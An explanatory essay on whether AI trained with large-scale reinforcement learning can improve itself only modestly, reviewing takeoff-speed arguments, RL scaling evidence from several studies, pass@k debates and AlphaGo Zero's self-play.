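# Whether AI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning can improve itself only modestly, and what that means for takeoff speed

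## The claim and the ideas behind it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a more capable system, which is then even better at building the next one. The idea has been central to thinking about advanced AI since the 1960s because this process might take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. Researchers call that transition takeoff, and its speed refers to how long it lasts. Guesses have ranged from hours to decades.

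One argument for a slow takeoff starts from how companies now build AI. A leading system comes out of a huge, expensive training run, and many researchers have already worked on making such runs efficient. On this argument, the system is therefore close to the best that its hardware and data allow. It could improve itself or its successor modestly, but then it would have to wait for more chips and data.

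### How developers make a current system

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the code that arranges the operations (the architecture) and the code that trains the network, but they do not write the weights. The weights start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent changes them in many small steps, each chosen to slightly improve the network's output by some numerical measure.

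In pretraining, that measure is how well the network predicts the next piece of text across a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any document plausibly, but does not reliably complete hard tasks correctly.

Developers then add large-scale reinforcement learning, giving the model very many tasks and rewarding successful attempts. Much of the reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can check whether code passes its tests or a maths answer matches the known one. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts to write a function that sorts a list, and four pass. In one common version of the method, a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below it. Gradient descent shifts the weights to make the passing text more likely and the failing text less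 likely, in proportion to these differences. If all sixteen attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards with much of the jump in coding and mathematics that users noticed from early 2025. The technique leads models to write more before answering, because doing so makes a correct answer more likely. Salvaggio cautions that progress on tasks a program can grade does not by itself show progress on the other abilities that self-improvement would need. *Sparks of RSI?* ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement) is more hopeful, and describes the technique as the only current method that gives language models a wide variety of deep skills. If AI systems could do the routine research needed to apply it to new subjects,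 they could add such skills to their successors without waiting for people.

### The older picture

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The blog Planned Obsolescence pairs this passage with a more modest modern version, in which researchers use their existing models to do part of the work of designing the next ones, and so produce each generation faster than the last.

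Good did not explain how the machine would do this. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who did much to popularise the term "recursive self-improvement", proposed a mechanism he called a seed AI, a program designed from the start to improve itself. It would need to understand the purpose and structure of its own source code, and to rewrite that code while keeping its goals intact. Yudkowsky gave the example of asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories than an existing one, X. This looks like an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI's own memory uses X. If the AI finds a better algorithm, it can install it and approach its next problem with a better memory. Because this process involves no training run, each round of improvement takes only as long as the AI needs to think and edit its code.

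In 2008 Yudkowsky also described how such a loop affects growth. If something improves at a constant rate m, its level after time t is y = mt, a straight line. If each improvement also raises the rate of improvement, then dy/dt = my, and y grows like e^(mt), as savings do when the owner reinvests the interest. Yudkowsky expected an AI with many such feedbacks acting on one another either to stall quickly, because improvements stopped leading to further improvements, or to improve explosively. Steady, moderate growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely. People who argue that self-improvement will be modest are in effect expecting the loop to stall while chips and data continue their ordinary growth.

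Yudkowsky's position runs together two properties of takeoff that later writers pulled apart. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls progress discontinuous when AI switches to a new mode of growth, so that its ability, or the rate at which its ability rises, jumps. Fast takeoff needs no jump. A single smooth curve is enough if it is steep, for instance a hyperbolic one. (With dy/dt = y², each doubling takes half as long as the one before.) The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of earlier progress it would have taken to gain the same amount. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* the group found no argument that convinced it to expect a large one, though it regarded the question as open. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-level ability across the board.)

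The words "slow" and "gradual" can mislead here too. When AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah in 2019 (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*), he was a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley and expected a gradual takeoff, meaning that systems twice as able as a human would come before systems three or four times as able. He stressed that this need not take a long time. The argument for modest self-improvement implies something stronger, that takeoff will be slow in calendar time, because chip factories and data collection set its pace.

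### What deep learning changed

Trained networks make poor seed AIs. Gradient descent found their weights by a kind of search, and nobody designed the result to have separate parts, such as a memory algorithm, that an engineer or the network itself could replace. Researchers can inspect a network's internals and sometimes change a behaviour by editing them, but this is far from rewriting a well-organised program. To get a better mind, an AI of this type mostly has to train a new one, and a leading training run takes months and is very expensive.

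The main reason people gave for expecting AI to go from human level to vastly superhuman within days or weeks was that it would rewrite its own code. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, has since become the way to build AI, and it does not work by self-rewriting code. Sceptics of explosive takeoff therefore conclude that anyone who expected such a rapid jump for that reason should now be much less confident in it. They still expect feedback loops, but through the training of successors, with the expense of each run slowing the process.

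They have a second argument, which would apply even to a seed AI. Computer scientists can prove that solving some problems by any method requires at least a certain amount of work. For many interesting problems, the work grows much faster than the size of the problem, so doubling the computing power lets a machine handle only slightly bigger problems. If intelligence is roughly the ability to solve problems, it should grow more slowly than computing power, and no rewriting of the code can change that. Measurements of language models seem to fit this argument, since prediction error falls by smaller and smaller amounts as training runs grow.

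The main reply to the first argument is that a deep learning system's source code is its training pipeline, not its weights. The weights resemble compiled code, the machine-readable file that a programmer never edits by hand. Programmers edit the code that defines the architecture, gathers and prepares the data, runs the training, and puts the finished network to use, and a language model can read and work on all of it. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021) gives an older and stranger answer, which counts the circuits that form inside the network during training as its source code. On that view, training is already a form of self-rewriting, and the AI doesn't need to read research papers, just as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, didn't need to study human experts.

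The reply about the pipeline is right, because AI can already edit the code behind AI. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. But the reply doesn't answer the sceptics' point about the resources self-improvement requires. A seed AI would know within moments whether its new memory algorithm worked, whereas testing a change to a training pipeline requires training a network with it. Small test runs help, but they also take chips and time.

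Sceptics answered the pipeline reply by doubting that better code would gain very much, since returns to computing power diminish whatever algorithm is used. This inference seems to me too quick, because diminishing returns alone don't determine how large the gains from better code would be.

An algorithm that does the same job ten times faster still gives a tenfold gain, even if the returns to computing power diminish exactly as before. Limits of this kind constrain growth in the very long run but have little bearing on the next factor of ten or a thousand. The evidence from language models was also narrower than it looked. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* pointed out that nearly all the known scaling laws described models learning to predict their data, and that reinforcement learning might behave differently.

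### What "improving itself" can mean

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. This matters in practice because an AI system can contribute to a more capable one in several ways, and these have different limits.

- It can get more training. The recipe stays the same and the run goes on for longer, or covers more tasks. The cost is mostly computing power.
- It can learn from its own output. The model produces solutions or practice problems, something picks out the good ones, and the model trains on those. Reinforcement learning already contains a version of this. The difficulty lies in the picking out: Salvaggio compares a loop that is closed to outside correction to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker.
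- It can find better algorithms. Here the AI does the work of an AI researcher and improves the training pipeline. When the same capability comes to need less training compute (computing power spent on training), that is software progress, and it can happen while the stock of chips stays fixed.
- It can bring about more hardware, by designing better chips, helping to build factories, or earning the money to buy more. Factories and power stations take years to build, at least while people build them.

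An improvement of any of these kinds is recursive only if it also makes the system better at making the next improvement. For example, becoming more fluent in Portuguese improves a model, but probably doesn't make its successor arrive any sooner.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument for modest self-improvement runs like this:

1. The first AI system able to do AI research at a human level will come from large-scale reinforcement learning on top of pretraining, in something close to the largest training run that anyone can afford.
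2. Researchers will already have optimised the recipe for that run heavily.
3. So the system, or anyone else, can gain only a little more from the same hardware and data.
4. Larger gains will need more hardware and more data, and these arrive slowly.
5. So takeoff will be slow.

The size of the training run matters to the argument because if the first such system used only a hundredth of the available chips, its developers could immediately train a far larger version, and capability might leap without any new idea. They couldn't do this if the first run were already near the limit of what is feasible.

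Parts of this reasoning are older than the systems it describes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, from August 2019, Gleave, another Berkeley doctoral student in AI safety, said he thought sudden jumps in AI were very unlikely. Progress had come from accumulating many tricks and using a lot of computing power, so he did not expect a single insight to transform the field. He also did not expect a sudden large increase in computing power, because rich organisations were already spending billions on it and would be "very close to the physical limits". This states the point about size well, but Gleave was talking about hardware and did not go on to discuss self-improvement. He seems to have considered the software far from finished, since he listed memory, the transfer of skills between tasks and the need for huge amounts of data as problems that would each take a lot of research,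 and gave only a 10 to 20% chance that small variations on the techniques of 2019 would lead to AGI.

Shah, interviewed the same month, anticipated the first step of the argument. He thought the most likely early route to AGI was to train a system, probably by reinforcement learning, on a very wide range of tasks with a lot of computing power. He did not suggest that such a system would be near the best possible. In one gradual takeoff he imagined, an AI designs another that starts out weaker but learns faster and then overtakes it. Neither interview contains the whole argument, so it would be wrong to credit it to either man.

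*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when AI coding tools could do little more than junior programming, comes closer to the conclusion. Its example is a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets. The firm pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than sixteen years to pay for itself. The savings could fund more research, but this feedback is far too weak to make progress accelerate. The essay suggests that feedback in AI research may also be too weak, as computing power for experiments runs short, human-written training data runs out, and each further advance takes more effort than the last. It does not rule out an acceleration once AI is well above human level.

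The essay's reasoning differs from the five steps because it relies on improvements taking more and more effort, whereas the third step is that few improvements are left. A field might have enormous room for progress and still advance slowly because each discovery takes more effort than the one before, or it might have little room left and use it up in a month. The third step therefore needs its own argument. Whether the growing effort stops the loop depends on how quickly it grows compared with the AI's ability to supply it.

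### Best known and best possible

The second step is the argument usually offered, that so many capable people have worked on the recipe that there cannot be much left to find. This confuses the best known system, which is the best anyone can now build with given hardware and data, with the best possible system, which is the best that the same hardware and data would allow in principle. A system built with the largest feasible run and the most refined recipe is close to the best known almost by definition, but that doesn't show it is close to the best possible.

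Both are known for sorting. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most about 18.95 million comparisons to put a million items in order by comparing them two at a time. Mathematicians have proved that no method of this type can guarantee to finish in fewer than about 18.49 million, so no AI, however intelligent, could reduce the guaranteed number by more than about 2.5%. If training a network were like this, the third step would be sound. But nobody has proved a comparable bound for learning from text or from rewarded attempts. The effort people have already put in is weak evidence of one, because they tend to exhaust the easy gains within a method and may still miss a better method. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* itself predicts that progress will come as a series of S-shaped curves, with each approach levelling off until somebody finds the next.

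Two facts suggest the gap is wide. First, the compute needed to reach a given capability has kept falling, so the best known recipe of each past year was clearly not the best possible. Second, people learn language and most other things from far less data than a language model uses, so a much more data-efficient way of learning exists. But evolution may have built a good deal of knowledge into the brain, in which case a child's ability to learn from little data depends on a very long earlier search. Shah thought that babies probably learn most of what they know from experience, but he counted this among his main uncertainties. The brain is also different hardware, so it is better evidence of what can be learned from limited data than of what can be learned with a fixed stock of chips.

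Researchers can put the disagreement in numbers using effective compute, which is the physical compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its researchers then find a method that reaches the same capability with a quarter as many. If the company uses the new method for another run of 10²⁶ operations, that run's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶ by the standard of the old method. If it also doubles its chips and runs them for the same length of time, the effective compute is 8 × 10²⁶.

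Suppose that the best possible software is only 1.5 times as efficient as the best known. An AI that found every remaining improvement would raise effective compute by half. If hardware growth alone doubled training compute every year, that gain would equal about seven months of hardware growth, and the third step would hold. If the best possible software is instead a thousand times as efficient, the same AI could gain the equivalent of ten years of hardware growth without new chips, though how quickly it could do so is a separate question.

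## How capability grows with more reinforcement learning

A developer with a trained model and spare chips can try to improve the model by giving it more reinforcement learning. If capability rose steadily with more training, an AI system could make its successor much better just by running the existing training method for longer. The argument that AI can improve itself only modestly therefore depends on extra training adding little capability, at least at the scale on which leading companies now train.

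### One step of training

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks the next one at random according to those probabilities. Two attempts at the same problem therefore usually differ. Reinforcement learning depends on this variation, because one attempt may succeed where another fails.

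Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on maths problems using a fairly typical set-up. They divided their chips into generators, which ran the model to write attempts, and trainers, which adjusted its weights. In each step of the basic version, the generators wrote 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, with room in each attempt for about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 of final solution. A program graded the answers, the trainers adjusted the weights by comparing each attempt's grade with the average for its problem, and the generators continued with the new weights.

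Many recipes also divide each score by the standard deviation of the scores for that problem, which gives rare successes more weight. If four of sixteen attempts pass, each pass counts for 1.73 instead of 0.75. If only one passes, it counts for 3.87 instead of 0.94. Khatri and colleagues got similar results with and without this division.

The generators are often a few updates behind the trainers, so they produce attempts using slightly outdated weights. To correct for this, the trainers multiply each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the generator wrote it. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.22 gets a ratio of 1.1. Any small error in these probabilities directly affects the update.

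### Why a long attempt teaches so little

This procedure doesn't identify which part of an attempt made it succeed. Every token in a 10,000-token solution gets the same credit or blame, including the correct steps that came before a slip in the last line. Good steps appear more often in successful attempts, so the errors in credit average out, but only over many attempts.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits at the start, and Ord estimates about 3 bits once the network predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, however long the attempt. For a 10,000-token attempt, that is at most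 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits in pretraining. An agent working on a long software task might write a million tokens before it gets a score, which would make the difference a factor of millions.

A pass/fail score usually carries less than one bit of information. If attempts pass with probability p, the score carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This equals 1 when half the attempts pass, 0.81 when a quarter do, and only 0.08 when either one in a hundred or ninety-nine in a hundred do. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and have to replace them as the model improves.

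These ratios describe the most a model could learn from each token, and Ord does not claim that they translate directly into capability. A model may fall short of the limit in pretraining too. Graders can sometimes give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. One bit about whether a program works is probably worth more than many bits about the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

A constant penalty, even a factor of a million, does not worsen returns to scale. It multiplies the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, so a tenfold increase in compute still brings as much improvement as it would without the penalty. Returns get worse only if the penalty grows during training, which can happen because models tend to write longer attempts as they learn. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts already made, total compute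 grows with the square of that number, and a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts.

### The measured curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring returns (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion weights and a set of about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, and every hundred steps they measured the share of attempts at these that passed. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

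R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, R is the pass rate at that point and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. Its pass rate is 40% at 2,000 GPU-hours, 52% at 8,000, about 58% at 32,000, and just over 59% at 128,000. Stopping at 8,000 GPU-hours would give most of the improvement seen at 128,000 with a sixteenth of the compute.

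In their largest run, the researchers fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve to 100,000, and the actual results followed it closely. Any pass rate must level off by 100%, but the best recipe they tested had a fitted ceiling of only 61%.

So a longer run of the same recipe brings only modest gains once it is well up the curve. But the recipe can be changed, and most of the study consists of changing one part at a time to see whether this moves the ceiling or only helps the model approach it faster.

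| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | Much higher | Beat the smaller model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute |
| Room for 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems per step | Higher | Slower at first |
| More exact arithmetic in the network's last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe | No clear gain |
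| A different update formula (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher in an early recipe, about the same in the final one | Faster |
| Generators that keep writing while the trainers update | About the same | Much faster |
| Other ways of averaging and rescaling scores | Little change | Small gains |

The result about exact arithmetic is the most instructive for the argument about self-improvement. Generators and trainers run different software, which rounds numbers slightly differently, and this distorted the ratios that correct for outdated weights. By making the arithmetic more exact, the researchers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model, problems and chips. Anyone who had concluded from the lower ceiling that the method was nearly exhausted would have been wrong.

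The study also contains some evidence for the other side. The researchers combined all the best choices into one recipe and then removed them one at a time. Most removals hardly changed the ceiling and mainly slowed training. The improvements overlapped, so their separate gains cannot simply be added together, as one would expect if this family of refinements were running out.

But the curve describes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. The researchers used more compute by repeating the same 53,000 problems, so they partly measured how much the model could learn from those problems, and a company can write new ones. The study doesn't establish how the ceiling depends on the number of problems or the amount of pretraining. It was also small, using a similar number of GPU-hours to the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early Chinese model of this kind. R1-Zero's reinforcement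 learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining.

### Ord's estimate for the largest models

Leading companies treat the corresponding curves for their own models as confidential. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, pieced an estimate together from charts that OpenAI had published when it launched its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. (Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer.)

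The o1 charts show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies inference compute, the computing power used to run the finished model, here by letting it think for longer. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute. The o3 chart fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

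Ord compares this with pretraining, where each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, a jump of that size needs 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

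The middle link in this chain has some independent support. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, finds that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Ord assumes 1.5. Using 1.4 changes the million to about 400,000, which makes no practical difference.

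The slope for reinforcement learning is much less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord read it off a few points on charts whose axes mostly lacked numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the final recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method that DeepSeek introduced. Those experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the comparison is only suggestive. But doubling the slope would make it equal to the slope for inference in Ord's calculation, and the million would shrink to a thousand. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently at the time of o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total cost.

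Ord's figure is best read as an estimate of how much compute OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 methods would need if nobody improved them. It is a weak forecast, because small errors in the slope become enormous when extrapolated over six orders of magnitude. But even a thousandfold increase would be far more than a company could get by reallocating its existing chips. On either figure, an AI that only trained its successor for longer with the same methods would soon have to wait for more hardware.

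### Longer reasoning and larger tasks

Ord also claims that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose 9 percentage points when the model used as many tokens as before and another 15 when it used more, so longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the improvement. On a mock version of AIME, the corresponding gains were 4 and 45 points, and longer reasoning accounted for 92%. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 used about 30 times as many tokens as the earlier model it was probably developed from.

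A company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. If progress required ever longer reasoning, the cost of each answer would rise until AI was no longer cheaper than a person. A system that improved itself by reasoning longer could run fewer and fewer copies on the same chips.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in February 2026 with *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Models use more tokens partly because they now do larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. Greenblatt therefore measures the cost of AI as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work.

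Suppose one model completes a one-hour programming task for $5 when a person would charge $100, and its successor completes an eight-hour task for $40 when a person would charge $800. Spending per task has risen eightfold, but the AI still costs 5% as much as the person, so this trend is sustainable. If the successor instead needed $40 for the one-hour task, further increases like that would soon eliminate the AI's price advantage.

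Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The reply offers a way to test this, which is to check whether the cost of tasks at the edge of a model's ability has risen faster than their length. But its graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea, so the question remains open.

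The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ord's figures for AIME compare models on the same problems, where extra tokens mean spending more on the same work. Greenblatt's point applies to software projects and research, which matter more for self-improvement. Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling, by very roughly five to ten times a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. A high cost at launch therefore delays many uses by a year or two, though Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

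Greenblatt's reply shows that dependence on longer reasoning needn't make AI uneconomic, but it doesn't affect Ord's estimate of the slope. Reinforcement learning could still need a great deal of compute for each further gain.

### New abilities or old ones

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds any ability, and think it only makes a model do more reliably what the base model could already do. If they are right, pretraining sets a limit on a model's abilities that no amount of reinforcement learning can raise.

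The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers estimate pass@k by sampling more than k attempts, counting the correct ones, and calculating the chance that a random k of them include at least one correct attempt. A high pass@1 means that the model is reliable, while a high pass@1000 means only that it solves most problems at least once in 1,000 attempts.

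Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. For example, a test might have two problems, each of which the base model solves in 5% of attempts. After training, the model might solve one in 90% of attempts and never solve the other, which would raise its pass@1 from 5% to 45%. But in 100 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only one, so pass@100 would fall from over 99% to 50%.

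Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Across several model families and training algorithms, the trained models did better when both had few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The base models could also already have produced the reasoning in the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the base model bounds what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, did introduce new patterns of reasoning.

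A model given hundreds of attempts at an AIME maths problem may guess the answer, because the answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation for success in programming, where the code has to pass tests. A more serious limitation is that these models had particular amounts of training, and longer or broader training might have given a different result.

ProRL, a project from the same year, trained a small model for longer. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model, which had 1.5 billion weights, trained for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours and several measures to keep training stable and the model's attempts varied. It found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. This result may not carry over to large models, which have more ability for training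 to bring out. Still, it is evidence against the general claim that reinforcement learning can only rearrange abilities the base model already has.

The dispute continued in three 2026 papers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes reinforcement learning's contribution as a few decisions that the base model would not make, while *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* examines where training narrows the range of solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* disagrees with Yue and colleagues. On very hard problems, reinforcement learning usually has no successes to learn from, because every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, sixteen attempts will include a success less than 2% of the time. A curriculum starts with easier problems so that the model has some chance of solving the hard ones by the time it reaches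 them.

For long tasks, it becomes harder to distinguish new abilities from old ones. A base model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 70% of the time will complete the whole task about three times in 10¹⁶ attempts, which in practice means never. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete the long task 37% of the time. The base model was already capable of every step, but nobody could have gotten it to complete the whole task by repeated sampling.

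Epoch AI similarly observes that reinforcement learning has let real models complete tasks that earlier versions could not manage with any amount of inference compute. These include many of the software tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a piece of work AI can handle. Yue and colleagues' findings probably hold for short problems with a moderate amount of training, but they don't establish a limit on AI research, which consists of long chains of steps.

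### Better tasks

Reinforcement learning also depends on a supply of good tasks. Each task comes in an environment, along with the tools to attempt it and a way to grade the result. For example, an environment might contain a copy of a software project with a bug and a hidden set of tests. In 2025 some people argued that companies had so far used poor environments, and that capability would jump once they obtained good ones.

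Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). Companies had been improving their environments all along, and this had probably produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already included such improvements. Each advance looks large enough to break the trend from inside a company, but it takes a constant supply of them to keep the trend going. Greenblatt allowed that a real breakthrough could happen, and counted perhaps two in the previous twenty years or so: deep learning at scale and the scaling of pretraining.

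Greenblatt expects companies to buy far better environments over time. A billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each, and that may be a twentieth or less of what the biggest spenders could devote to AI in a year. Training on one hard software task may cost $10 to $1,000 in compute, so it makes sense to spend a similar amount on creating the task. Progress could accelerate if AI systems come to build good environments themselves. Greenblatt expects this effect to be gradual, because he thinks AI systems will become useful assistants in this work long before they can do it alone.

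This reasoning counts against a sudden leap, but it does not suggest that current systems are near their limits. If anything, it suggests they have room to improve, since a trend that depends on continual improvements to the recipe could not have continued if the recipe had been nearly finished. Greenblatt also thinks that companies often botch their largest runs. They get only one or a few attempts at each new scale, on unfamiliar clusters of chips, and by the time they have learned to train well at that scale they have moved on to a larger one. The largest run is therefore unlikely to be the best optimised, contrary to what the argument for modest self-improvement assumes. The loss is probably limited, because a company could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems, and Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year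 of progress.

It is less clear how far the new skills spread. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies would not pay for training environments that teach web browsing or spreadsheet use if their models could pick up such skills on the job, as people do. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the areas a company chooses and less of the unplanned breadth that pretraining produced. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

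Narrow skill would be a serious drawback in an AI meant to do every job. It might matter less for self-improvement, since companies can train their models directly on AI research. They can easily grade whether code runs faster or a small model trains better, though grading the choice of a research question is much harder.

### The one-off catch-up

Reinforcement learning at first improved models with very little additional compute because companies had been doing so little of it. If a company uses 1 unit of compute on reinforcement learning for every 100 units on pretraining, it can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold, to match pretraining, and only about double its total training compute, from 101 units to 200. The next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about fifty, from 200 units to 10,100.

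Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold, while at most doubling their total training compute. Charts from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released that July, was trained with as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before further growth in reinforcement learning required large increases in total compute.

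*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, links this catch-up to an acceleration in capabilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months, but among models released in 2024 and 2025 they doubled roughly every three and a half. Two years at the faster rate make them about ten times longer than the old trend would have. Epoch AI's broader capabilities index also began rising faster in 2024. The post predicts a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the compute budget, but says that AI help with research could make horizons grow faster instead.

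The early signs were ambiguous. Some readers of the post noticed that the horizon's growth seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower rate after o3 when measured on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The usual 50% measure showed no slowdown, but some METR staff thought noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates.

Benchmark results alone cannot show how capability grows with more reinforcement learning, because pretraining, software and inference were all changing too. Direct evidence would have to come from companies' records of how they divide their training compute, which they seldom publish. The limit on how fast reinforcement learning compute can grow is more certain. Total training compute has historically grown by three to four times a year, and once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of it, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the total.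 Another hundredfold increase would then take three to four years. Any faster improvement would have to come from better recipes, better tasks or a better base model.

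## Whether a model can get better from its own output

When more of the same training brings only small gains, a developer can look for more or better training material. In the most literal form of self-improvement, the model produces that material itself. It writes answers, and sometimes the problems too, then trains on whatever passes a check. If each round made the model better at producing material for the next, it could keep improving without new human data.

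### AlphaGo Zero

Learning from its own output worked very well for a program that plays the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program to which DeepMind gave only the rules. Its neural network started with random weights. For any position, the network output a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program searched ahead by running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, following promising lines of play and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The moves this search selected were usually much stronger than the network's first choices.

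AlphaGo Zero played against itself in this way, and the rules determined the winner of each game. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

Over three days the program played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the games of human experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. The best earlier programs had learned from human games, and these results showed that much stronger play was possible.

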